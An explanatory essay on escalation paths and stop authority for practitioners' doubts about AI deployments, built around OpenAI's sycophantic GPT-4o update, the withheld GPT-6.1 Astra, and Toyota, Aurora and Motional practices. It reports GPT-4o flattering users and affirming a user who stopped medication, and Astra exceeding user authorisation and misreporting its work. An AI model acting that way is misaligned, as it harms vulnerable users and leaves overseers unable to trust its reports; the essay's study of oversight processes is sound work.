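# Professional uncertainty as a reason to review AI deployments: escalation paths and support for practitioners

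## Professional uncertainty and the decision to deploy an AI system

People who build, test or work with AI systems sometimes suspect that a system is unsafe, or wrong for its purpose, before they can show why. An organisation about to deploy the system must then decide whether to delay the launch, who will investigate the doubt, and what happens to the person who raised it. Deployment here means putting a system, or a change to it, into real use, including use inside the company that made it. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have procedures for handling such doubts. AI companies have less experience with them, and one has published a detailed account of a launch in which it overruled such a doubt and regretted it.

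### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In one case in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

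OpenAI explained the launch a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers had made several changes to the training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model for the kind of response that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

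The candidate model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. They also tested whether a malicious user could use the model to cause harm and how it answered questions about suicide or health. Failing either test could block the launch. Experienced model designers talked to it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and judged its manner against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

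Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to return every day. The launch process did not test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it and Anthropic, a rival, had built such a test in 2022.

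Some of the expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, some of them were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had a more definite worry. It found the new version too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user, and three employees said that the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The difference matters because colleagues can test for a named problem, which gives a decision-maker more to work with than a vague unease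 does.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model. The company has since called this the wrong decision and acknowledged that the testers had picked up a problem its metrics missed. In its account, it mentions launching and withholding the update, but not waiting a few days to find out what the testers had noticed.

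Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that a release involves hundreds of signals, and says that AI researchers build their careers on improving scores they can measure. He adds that models often seem weird in some way, and that testers can end up wondering whether they are imagining the oddity. Georgetown Law interprets the same facts more critically, saying that OpenAI deployed the model despite recognised problems, having cut its safety workforce and testing time over the previous year. Neither interpretation establishes how reliable such hunches are in general, because OpenAI describes a single launch and doesn't report how many earlier updates felt off to testers but turned out to be harmless.

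Users complained immediately. After two days of monitoring, late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates.

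OpenAI also announced changes to its launch process. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give spot checks more weight in the final decision, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not confirm any of this and asked who had been accountable for authorising the release.

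### Doubt without proof

The testers' reaction can be called professional uncertainty, which is a practitioner's considered doubt about whether a system is safe or fit for its use, without proof that it is not. Their doubt was considered, rather than a passing dislike, because they knew the Model Spec well and had spent a good deal of time with the model.

A known rule violation is easier to handle. If a tester had shown that the update was sycophantic, it would have been clear from the Model Spec whether that was acceptable, and only the remedy would have been open to argument. But the testers had not shown this, and by OpenAI's account none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for tone had identified the problem, and with it the rule at stake, but that the launch process included no test that could have confirmed the team's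 suspicion.

The GPT-4o testers sensed that something was slightly off in a model that had passed its tests, whereas OpenAI had test results to support the concerns it acted on in September 2026, when it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the two weaknesses were in staying within what the user had authorised and in telling the user what work it had done (Ayobami, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*). In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science,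 found it peculiar that anyone should debate such a case, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

Professional uncertainty also differs from the confidence score an AI system may attach to an answer. A physician can accept a diagnostic tool's estimate of a 70 per cent probability of bacterial infection and still doubt that the tool should be used on her ward.

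### Why some doubts have no percentage

A manager who hears a professional's doubt will often want a figure for how likely it is that something is wrong. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) explains why the professional may not have one. It distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information could in principle fill, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which remains because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. Ethical uncertainty is a form of hermeneutic uncertainty that arises because human values are unfinished and still changing.

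Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who visits a doctor often, with vague and shifting complaints that might point to abuse at home. The doctor may be able to put a probability on each medical diagnosis. She must also judge how trauma could be shaping the symptoms, what to write in the record, and whether a direct question would put the patient at risk. She could not settle these questions from even an accurate probability of abuse. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with calculable odds from uncertainties without them. Delacroix and colleagues add situations in which odds are the wrong thing to ask for.

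The argument concerns how AI systems should express uncertainty to professionals, so applying it to launch decisions extends it. It only partly fits the case of the GPT-4o testers. A test could have answered the epistemic question of how often the update flattered people, but before anyone could write that test, someone had to decide where warmth turns into flattery, which is a matter of interpretation.

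People can produce figures once they have agreed on what to count. OpenAI later drew up categories of desired behaviour for conversations about mental health, with clinicians reviewing its areas of focus. It could then estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, that an update to GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o, had cut the rate of responses falling short of that standard by 65 per cent. A demand for a percentage may therefore come too early. Delacroix and colleagues observe that ethical positions often begin as unease and take shape through conversation, which is a reason to let people raise doubts before they are fully formed.

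### Who has these doubts, and when

A practitioner is anyone whose job gives them direct knowledge of an AI system, whether they build, test, approve, operate or work alongside it. This includes developers, testers and safety staff, as well as clinicians who read a tool's recommendations at the bedside, caseworkers whose benefit claims arrive with a risk score, and operators of partly automated vehicles. Their knowledge depends on their role. A tester sees thousands of responses but hardly any of their consequences. A caseworker may know a great deal about a family whose payment has stopped without knowing anything about how the system was trained.

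Practitioners' doubts can arise at any point in a system's life. A developer is in a good position to question how several changes will combine, which is where the GPT-4o update went wrong. Someone who approves uses of a model may have more doubts about the setting than about the model itself. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had such doubts in 2020 about Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that she tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues answered that adults should be free to do as they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

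After launch, practitioners may first see signs of a problem in what users tell them. In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate.

### From a doubt to a decision

An escalation path is the fixed route for taking a doubt to someone with the authority to act on it. It ends at the decision owner, the named person or body accountable for deciding whether a deployment goes ahead. Georgetown Law's question about who authorised the GPT-4o update asks who the decision owner was, and OpenAI's account identifies that owner only as "we".

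Besides launching or refusing to launch, a decision owner can order a temporary stop or delay while someone examines the doubt, with stated conditions for restarting. Beaumont reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and undertook to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is loose because the company judges its own confidence. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, raised a related worry about GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's collection. He welcomed the decision to withhold the model but wanted independent oversight and some way to determine how the company had reached that decision.

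Some organisations also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues sketch a procedure for AI developers in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* In their procedure, a team of critics attacks the argument before a decision-maker approves or rejects it. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced systems.

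The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development to its decommissioning, and they criticise AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on deployment. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument. A practitioner's judgement can support a safety case, since *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists expert-driven evidence among seven families of evidence. A practitioner's judgement can also be a defeater, a specific reason why a claim or its evidence might be wrong.

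Raising a doubt along an escalation path differs from whistleblowing, although the two can overlap. Wessex LMCs, a body that represents family doctors in the south of England, uses the term whistleblower for a worker who raises a concern about malpractice, risk, wrongdoing or possible illegality that harms or could harm others. It says the employer should ideally deal with the concern. By that definition, whistleblowing can be internal, and a risk alone is enough. But a tester who reports that a model feels off is asking a colleague with authority to look at it, not accusing anyone, and she usually gets an answer. If management ignores her and she goes to a regulator or the press, she becomes a whistleblower in the everyday sense.

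England's National Health Service explicitly invites staff to raise milder doubts. NHS England's *NHS freedom to speak up national Policy* (2022) lets staff raise anything that "doesn't feel right", and its *Internal Freedom to Speak Up (FTSU) Policy* (2020) urges NHS England's own employees not to wait for proof, adding that being mistaken does not matter if the concern is genuine. Staff can go to a line manager or to a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whose role is to hear such concerns, and NHS Employers (2026) also point them to a free, independent advice line. OpenAI has a Raising Concerns Policy for its staff, but some of the people who talked to Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the company asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

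### Four views on what a doubt should do

- Any practitioner should be able to stop a deployment on doubt alone, without first getting approval.
- Practitioners should take their doubts to a named decision owner, who weighs them with everything else and remains free to go ahead.
- The organisation should record every doubt in the safety case and answer it there before it deploys the system.
- Practitioners need protection from retaliation, and advice from people outside the organisation, because an employer that wants to launch is a poor judge of doubts about launching.

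An organisation could adopt more than one of these views, but they differ on what should follow from a practitioner's doubt alone. If the GPT-4o testers had had the authority to stop the update, they could have held it until somebody explained what they were noticing. A decision owner who had heard their concerns might still have launched it, as OpenAI did. The views also differ on whether the practitioner has to show that there is a fault or the organisation has to show that there is none, and on whether a written answer to the doubt improves the decision or only adds to the record.

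On the fourth view, the problem lies elsewhere. OpenAI's testers did speak up and the company heard them, so protection alone would probably have changed little that week. Protection matters more where people keep quiet or are punished for speaking up. Doubts can also be false alarms, leading to reviews that find no fault. How many of these an organisation should tolerate depends on the consequences of a pause, the consequences of a bad launch, and how often practitioners' doubts turn out to be right.

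## The view that anyone may stop a deployment on doubt alone

Stop authority is a person's right to pause work or a deployment without first getting approval. Toyota gave a version of it to its assembly line workers decades ago, and some developers of self-driving vehicles now give one to all their employees. People who would extend it to all AI deployments claim that a practitioner's doubt can justify a short delay even when it is probably wrong.

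### The case for stopping on doubt

The person closest to the work often sees a fault first. In some of the self-driving trucks run by Aurora, an American company, a co-pilot watches on a laptop how the system perceives the vehicles, pedestrians and lanes around it. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the co-pilot tells the person at the wheel about anything that looks unusual. If a pedestrian appears on the display a moment too late, the co-pilot knows at once. Managers find out later, if a summary of the logs includes it.

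Companies that invite staff to call for a stop tend to cite the employees' expertise as the reason. Toyota UK's *Andon* treats every worker as an expert in their own field, and Motional (2021), a robotaxi developer, assumes the same of all its employees. Expertise in one job doesn't qualify anyone to judge a whole system, but noticing that something has changed takes less knowledge than explaining why.

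A pause can also be undone, unlike many harms. If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update, its users would have kept the existing model for a few more days. Once the update was out, the company could restore an earlier version but not take back the replies people had already read. This argument is weaker for a system that people already depend on. Switching off a hospital's diagnostic tool can delay treatment, and the delay may do permanent harm. The argument works best before a launch, or where an older version or a human can take over.

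Finally, requiring proof keeps people from raising doubts early. When somebody first notices a problem, there may be no test to confirm it. If the organisation listens only to people with proof, the doubter must either keep quiet or investigate alone, perhaps without access to the necessary data. Under stop authority, the doubter only has to speak up, and others are responsible for finding out what is wrong.

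This matters more because speaking up has personal consequences. In LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the consultant Mark Graban describes the choice a factory worker faces. Calling for a stop immediately brings a supervisor over and attaches the worker's name to whatever happens next, while staying silent lets the worker go home at the usual time and leaves the defect for someone else to deal with later. Graban considers silence a rational choice in most workplaces. Having to prove the fault first would make speaking up even harder.

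### From the andon cord to "stop when unsure"

The Lean Enterprise Institute describes an andon, from the Japanese for "lamp", as a board above a production line with a number for each workstation. When a worker on an assembly line notices something abnormal, they pull a cord or push a button, and their station's number lights up. LeanBlog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces Toyota's first andon to an engine machining line at the plant now known as Honsha.

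In a 1992 booklet quoted by LeanBlog, Toyota explains that after a worker pulls the cord, the supervisor hurries to the station while the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends. The line stops there only if the supervisor and the worker haven't solved the problem, and Toyota doesn't let work resume until it is solved. The short delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the stations in step with one another.

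Toyota UK wrote in its article that the alert automatically halts production, but when a reader queried this, it replied that the team leader first has a period in which to deal with the issue. LeanBlog (2026) calls the pull a stop request, which takes effect unless somebody solves the problem first. The worker still has real authority to stop the line, because the line stops by default and nobody has to approve it. A slow response from the supervisor makes a stop more likely.

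According to LeanBlog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), workers should pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem, and a team leader then arrives within seconds. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* describes pulling the cord as part of the job at Toyota, so workers have less reason to worry about whether a suspicion is worth anyone's time.

Toyota can respond this quickly because its team leaders don't spend every second producing parts, so they are free when a lamp lights. When no lamps are lit, according to LeanBlog, they investigate what caused earlier calls and try to prevent the same problems from recurring. The hardware matters less, and Toyota has replaced some cords with buttons. LeanBlog (2014) advises anyone adapting the idea to agree on who will respond and how quickly. Installing a cord doesn't ensure that people will use it. LeanBlog's *What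 Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a BBC report of about 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant and about two at Ford.

A related practice, "stop when unsure", appears in the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which the department still lists as current. Idaho National Laboratory, one of the department's laboratories, includes the practice in its own handbook as a tool for carrying out work, along with self-checks and peer checks. The laboratory's handbook also covers "gut feeling" in its material on preparing for a job. The laboratory thus treats stopping as an ordinary way to avoid errors, much like asking a colleague to check a reading.

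Toyota workers pull the andon cord when they notice or suspect a problem with the car or the machine, whereas a worker who stops when unsure only has to notice a gap in their own knowledge. That is closer to the position of an AI tester who can't say what is wrong with a model but can truthfully say she isn't sure about it.

However, applying the practice to a launch extends it considerably. A technician who stops when unsure mainly interrupts their own task, while a tester who stops a launch also interrupts everyone preparing it, most of whom may feel quite sure.

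### Aurora's grounding policy

Aurora develops a self-driving system for heavy trucks. In July 2026 it launched its second generation of driverless trucks, and its manufacturing partner Roush aimed to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Grounding, a term from aviation, means keeping vehicles off the road until someone clears them to return.

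Any employee at Aurora may trigger the policy. In his 2019 speech *Putting Safety into Practice*, chief executive Chris Urmson said it covers founders, engineers, vehicle operators and business analysts. New employees learn about it on their first day.

Urmson told staff to use their own judgement about what counted as a safety risk, and to err on the side of caution. Nat Beuse, then Aurora's chief safety officer, described an equally low threshold when he told Tech Brew (2024) that an employee could simply feel that the fleet shouldn't run that day. Aurora's formal documents are stricter. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) refers to employees who believe that there is "unmitigated fleet-wide risk exposure", and the Aurora report of 2025 refers to those who believe that an unreasonable risk exists. Someone with a vague doubt may not believe either of these things.

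The policy covers the whole fleet, but Aurora has described employees' power to stop it in different ways. In 2019, it said employees could ground the fleet. In Aurora's *Safety at Scale* (2022), they could "request" a halt, and in the self-assessment of the same year, a response team drawn from several departments made the decision. Beuse told Tech Brew that any employee could ground a fleet "no questions asked", with a process to adjudicate the matter afterwards. A year later, Aurora wrote that employees could report issues "for potential grounding".

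These descriptions may reflect a change of policy, or they may describe the same policy with different precision. The practical difference is whether trucks keep driving while the response team decides. If they do, employees have a right to prompt attention, which is valuable but falls short of stop authority.

The response team makes the urgent decision. For written safety concerns, the Aurora report of 2025 describes a slower procedure, in which the company's Safety Assurance team consults internal experts, looks for the root cause and assigns any corrective work. Beuse told Tech Brew that employees could use an internal website to look up any concern his team had reviewed in the previous two years. That lets people who raised a doubt find out what became of it. Aurora's *Why Every Month Should Be National Safety Month* credits such concerns with some of the company's most critical technological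 improvements, although these successes don't show how many other concerns led nowhere.

Aurora's grounding policy includes procedures for restarting, or "ungrounding", but the company's 2025 report doesn't name the person who approves it. The chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety and a Safety Review Board of senior leaders supports him, so they may be the ones who approve it. The report also describes the policy as covering "test vehicles". Aurora published the report shortly before its first driverless operations, so it's unclear whether the same rules now apply to trucks carrying customers' freight.

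### Motional's Red Button

Motional, a Boston-based company backed by the carmaker Hyundai, was running a supervised robotaxi service on the Las Vegas Strip when it published its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). Motional uses the name Red Button for both a physical control inside a vehicle, for urgent dangers, and an internal ticketing system, for concerns about hazards that haven't yet caused trouble.

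The control in the vehicle gives its operator stop authority in the full sense, since the operator can bring the car to a halt without consulting anyone. The ticketing system works differently, and Motional described its steps in 2021:

1. Any employee with a safety concern opens a ticket, or tells a manager, who must open one. The concern can be about how the vehicles drive, but also about unsafe development practices or power tools.
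2. The ticket alerts a local Triage Team. It does not automatically halt operations.
3. The Triage Team analyses the situation immediately and recommends an action.
4. The executive in charge of the region decides what to do.
5. Staff look for the root cause, choose a fix and track its progress.
6. Once the fix is in place, they close the ticket, and the organisation works on preventing similar problems.

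Motional requires little certainty from employees. Under the 2026 version, they can file a report, anonymously if they wish, when they believe that an immediate or elevated risk "may exist". The company presents pressing the button as a responsibility as well as a right, much as Toyota expects its workers to pull the cord.

If Motional decides to stop, it can ground a single vehicle, part of the fleet or more, depending on the concern. Operations resume only after staff have evaluated the issue, put suitable mitigations in place and obtained authorisation through the company's governance process. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's for resuming training in September 2026, because an outsider could at least ask for the evaluation and the list of mitigations. Motional doesn't say who signs the authorisation, but it does say that its Safety Review Board makes go/no-go decisions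 on software releases and deployments.

So Motional lets one person stop one car, but an executive decides whether to stop the fleet. There is some sense in this, because stopping one car causes little disruption and the danger may be seconds away, whereas stopping the fleet is far more disruptive and triage of a latent hazard can often wait an hour. But Toyota's line stops if nobody answers a pull of the andon cord, while Motional's cars keep driving if nobody answers a Red Button ticket. Someone who holds the stop-authority view would want a deadline, after which the affected cars stop unless the executive has decided otherwise.

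### When a doubt justifies a review

A simple calculation shows how a doubt can be worth acting on even though it is probably mistaken. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that a company makes 100 launches and that 5 of them have a serious hidden fault. Practitioners raise a doubt about half of the faulty launches and a tenth of the sound ones. On average, the launches divide up like this:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Chance of a fault |
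|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises a doubt | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 | 21% |
| Nobody raises a doubt | 2.5 | 85.5 | 88 | 2.8% |
| All launches | 5 | 95 | 100 | 5% |

The chance of a fault rises from 5 to 21 per cent when someone raises a doubt, and falls to 2.8 per cent when no one does. A doubted launch is still much more likely to be sound than faulty, so a manager who asks only whether the doubter is right will usually decide to go ahead.

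The better question is whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose that reviewers find a fault half the time when there is one, and that launching with the fault costs 20 times as much as the pause. If the chance of a fault is *p*, a review saves *p* × 0.5 × 20 pauses' worth of harm on average, which is 10*p*, and it costs one pause. It therefore pays when *p* is above 10 per cent. The general rule is:

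**threshold = cost of pause / (chance of finding the fault × cost of harm)**

A doubted launch, at 21 per cent, is well above the threshold, while a launch that nobody has doubted is well below it. The company should therefore review only the doubted launches, about 12 of the 100. Those reviews require 12 pauses and catch 1.25 faults on average, which saves the equivalent of 25 pauses. Reviewing all 100 launches would require 100 pauses and save the equivalent of only 50.

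About four in five reviews would be of sound launches. Because reviewers miss half of the real faults, about nine in ten reviews would find nothing. A company that judged its staff by how often they were right would conclude that they were wasting everyone's time, even though the policy was saving twice what it cost.

A launch that passes review may still be faulty. Of the 12 doubted launches, reviewers would pass 10.75 on average, and 1.25 of those would be faulty. A doubted launch that passes therefore has about a 12 per cent chance of being faulty, more than double the rate for launches in general. On these numbers, a second review would only just be worth doing, and only if it were independent of the first and equally good at finding faults. A company that didn't want to wait could restart with closer monitoring.

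If only one doubter in five speaks up, the company hears of 2.4 doubted launches instead of 12. A launch that someone objects to still has a 21 per cent chance of a fault, but one with no objection has a 4.6 per cent chance, barely below the 5 per cent for all launches, so managers learn almost nothing from silence. The net saving falls from 13 pauses to 2.6.

This last step assumes that people are equally likely to keep quiet about faulty and sound launches. Someone who favours a higher bar could object that asking for evidence would mainly filter out mistaken doubts. If so, it would be an improvement. But this is less likely for faults that nobody yet knows how to test for, because people who rightly suspect them have no evidence to offer.

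The answer also depends on how bad the fault could be. With a 21 per cent chance of a fault and reviewers who find half of them, a review is worthwhile only if the harm would be at least about ten times as bad as the pause. Doubt about a fatal braking error would easily justify a review, while doubt about an ugly menu probably wouldn't. Evidence is needed to show whether practitioners' real doubts are as informative as those in this invented example.

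### Disruption and misuse

If everyone can stop a deployment, so can people who are often mistaken, who dislike another team's project or who want leverage in a dispute with their manager. The problem grows with the number of employees. If each of 3,000 employees independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a given launch for no good reason, about 95 per cent of launches would face at least one groundless stop. In the worked example, stop authority is no longer worthwhile once staff halt nearly a quarter of the sound launches.

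An assembly line is less exposed to this problem, because workers there mostly report on the station in front of them. An AI company could move closer to that arrangement by letting only practitioners who have worked with a system stop its deployment. With 100 such people and the same rate of misuse, about 10 per cent of launches would face a groundless stop. The company would lose the occasional good warning from someone outside the group, but that person could still report the concern in the ordinary way.

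Defenders of stop authority reply that a stop needn't last long. Toyota's team leaders deal with most calls before the line reaches its fixed position, and Motional's Triage Team meets as soon as a ticket comes in. In the worked example, halving the cost of a pause would lower the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent, so a company that reviews doubts quickly can justify acting on weaker ones. Clear restart rules also help, because if the person who stopped the launch decided when it could resume, one stubborn employee could block it indefinitely. Motional's conditions leave that decision to the company.

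A company can also stop one use of a system without shutting down the rest. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States but kept its cars running on city streets. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, attributes the pause to intervention by California's regulators after repeated incidents in construction zones, so it wasn't a response to staff doubts. A chatbot developer might similarly limit an update to the small group of users who already have it.

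Bad faith is harder to deal with because it can look just like an honest mistake. Aurora's internal record of reviewed concerns could help colleagues notice someone who repeatedly raises baseless ones. Motional's anonymous reports protect nervous employees but would make such a pattern harder to spot. Punishing people who are wrong too often would deter honest doubt as well as misuse. According to LeanBlog, the real test of the andon cord is how a supervisor treats a worker who has been wrong twice in a row.

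A promise to keep the pause short is most convincing when reviewers can see the problem quickly. A Toyota team leader can look at a loose bolt, but a triage team has much less to inspect when a tester feels that a chatbot is slightly off. Reviewers could still hurry, but they would miss more faults. In the worked example, a review that cost half as much but found only one fault in ten would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fault were above 25 per cent, which is higher than the doubt suggests. For a doubt like the GPT-4o testers', the pause would have to last long enough for someone to write a test for sycophancy.

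## The view that doubts should inform a named decision-maker

People who hold this view want the decision owner to judge whether a vague doubt is worth the week it takes to write a test for it. In return, they think the organisation owes the doubter a hearing and an answer.

### The case for leaving the decision with its owner

Doubts can conflict. Before a chatbot update, one tester may find the new model too agreeable while another finds that it refuses too many reasonable medical questions, and fixing one problem may worsen the other. If each tester can block the update until she is satisfied, it may never launch. Someone has to decide which concern takes priority, preferably the person who will be accountable for the result.

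The doubter may also not know how much harm a delay would do. In the invented example of 100 launches, a review was worthwhile when the chance of a fault was above 10 per cent, and a doubt raised that chance to 21 per cent. Suppose the update also closes a security hole in the version people already use, which makes a pause three times as harmful. The threshold rises to 30 per cent, so the review is no longer worthwhile. A tester who had studied only the model's manner would reasonably ask for a pause that an engineer who knew about the hole would reasonably oppose.

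A decision owner can also combine what different people have noticed. Suppose that two teams test every update independently, and each has doubts about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. Each team that has a doubt multiplies them by 5 (0.5 / 0.1), and each team that has none multiplies them by about 0.56 (0.5 / 0.9). A team that has a doubt and hasn't heard from the other team should put the chance of a fault at 21 per cent. Someone who has heard from both teams should put it at 57 per cent if both have doubts and 13 per cent if only one does. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the decision owner should pause the update in the first case and launch it in the second, but a team with a doubt can't tell these cases apart by itself. The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, so if two testers talked each other into a worry,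 their doubts should count for little more than one tester's.

Anthropic makes a broader argument about delay in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Few testers are in a position to weigh this. But the argument applies to pauses long enough to change a company's standing among its rivals, and has little bearing on holding back an update for a week. Any developer could also use it to justify its own launch. Anthropic guards against that to some extent by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve the underlying risk report if a comparison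 with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

Finally, naming an owner makes it easier to keep track of who was responsible. If OpenAI had named a decision owner for the GPT-4o update, its staff would have known whom to persuade, and outsiders could have directed their questions to that person.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) comes close to this view. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

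The policy covers employees, interns and contractors. It opens by urging them to speak up about anything that "feels off". OpenAI used nearly the same words to describe its testers' reaction to GPT-4o. However, the policy then specifies possible violations and serious risks to health or safety.

For people with doubts, the most important change in OpenAI's 2026 policy is a separate category for AI safety concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety as a type of violation, meaning a breach of laws, regulations or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. A tester who only suspected that a model was harmful had no violation to report. Under the 2026 policy, an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include unsafe outputs, weak safeguards and gaps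 in the launch process. Intentional violations of its AI safety policies still count as misconduct, which OpenAI handles separately.

OpenAI wants staff to raise concerns first in ordinary conversations during research, product development and launches, because evaluating them takes a lot of context. Managers must listen, take concerns seriously and promptly pass them on. But staff can go to the Compliance team at any time, for example if they are uncomfortable with the usual channels or think an issue needs more attention. They can also use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages and can use to correspond with people who remain anonymous. OpenAI (2026) says it has had this line since April 2024.

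Compliance tracks the concern and reviews it with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, in which case the matter can end there. Otherwise it may refer the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Referral depends on Compliance and the experts it consults, and the person who raised the concern has no right to it.

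The review is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information, so Compliance doesn't have to determine whether the system is safe. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation and warns that some concerns won't be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

The people who approved the GPT-4o update knew that some testers had found the model slightly off, so under this test Compliance might well have concluded that the right people were involved. A tester would have had a better chance with the second half of the test, because a reviewer who asked what information was missing could have discovered that the company had no test for sycophancy. Much would have depended on how persistently Compliance pursued the question.

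Time would have been short, too. OpenAI sets time limits for reports of misconduct but none for AI safety concerns:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the reviewers | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding on sufficient information? |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No time limit |
| News of progress or outcome | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review has ended, with no time limit |
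| Later check on the person who reported | Possible 30–45 days after closure, for certain types of concern such as retaliation | None specified |

Someone who raises a doubt three days before a launch therefore has no assurance that anyone will acknowledge it in time, and the policy doesn't require the launch to wait for the review. Applying the misconduct time limits to doubts wouldn't help much, because thirty days is far too long for most doubts raised before a launch. A decision owner needs to hear such a doubt before the launch, however soon that is.

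OpenAI's good-faith standard protects people who report a safety concern without proof. They need only reasonably believe that the concern should be "further addressed", and they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, unless they knew that what they were reporting was false or misleading. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes honest feedback and performance management, and people may disagree about whether a particular act is retaliation.

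### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, had reviewed the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already working on a revision. Two weeks after the new version came out, AIWI published a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical, and called the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company.

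AIWI welcomed the central role of Compliance because it had worried that the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, were too involved. It also welcomed the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new time limits, but didn't mention that the limits apply only to misconduct, which makes them much less useful to someone with a doubt about a model.

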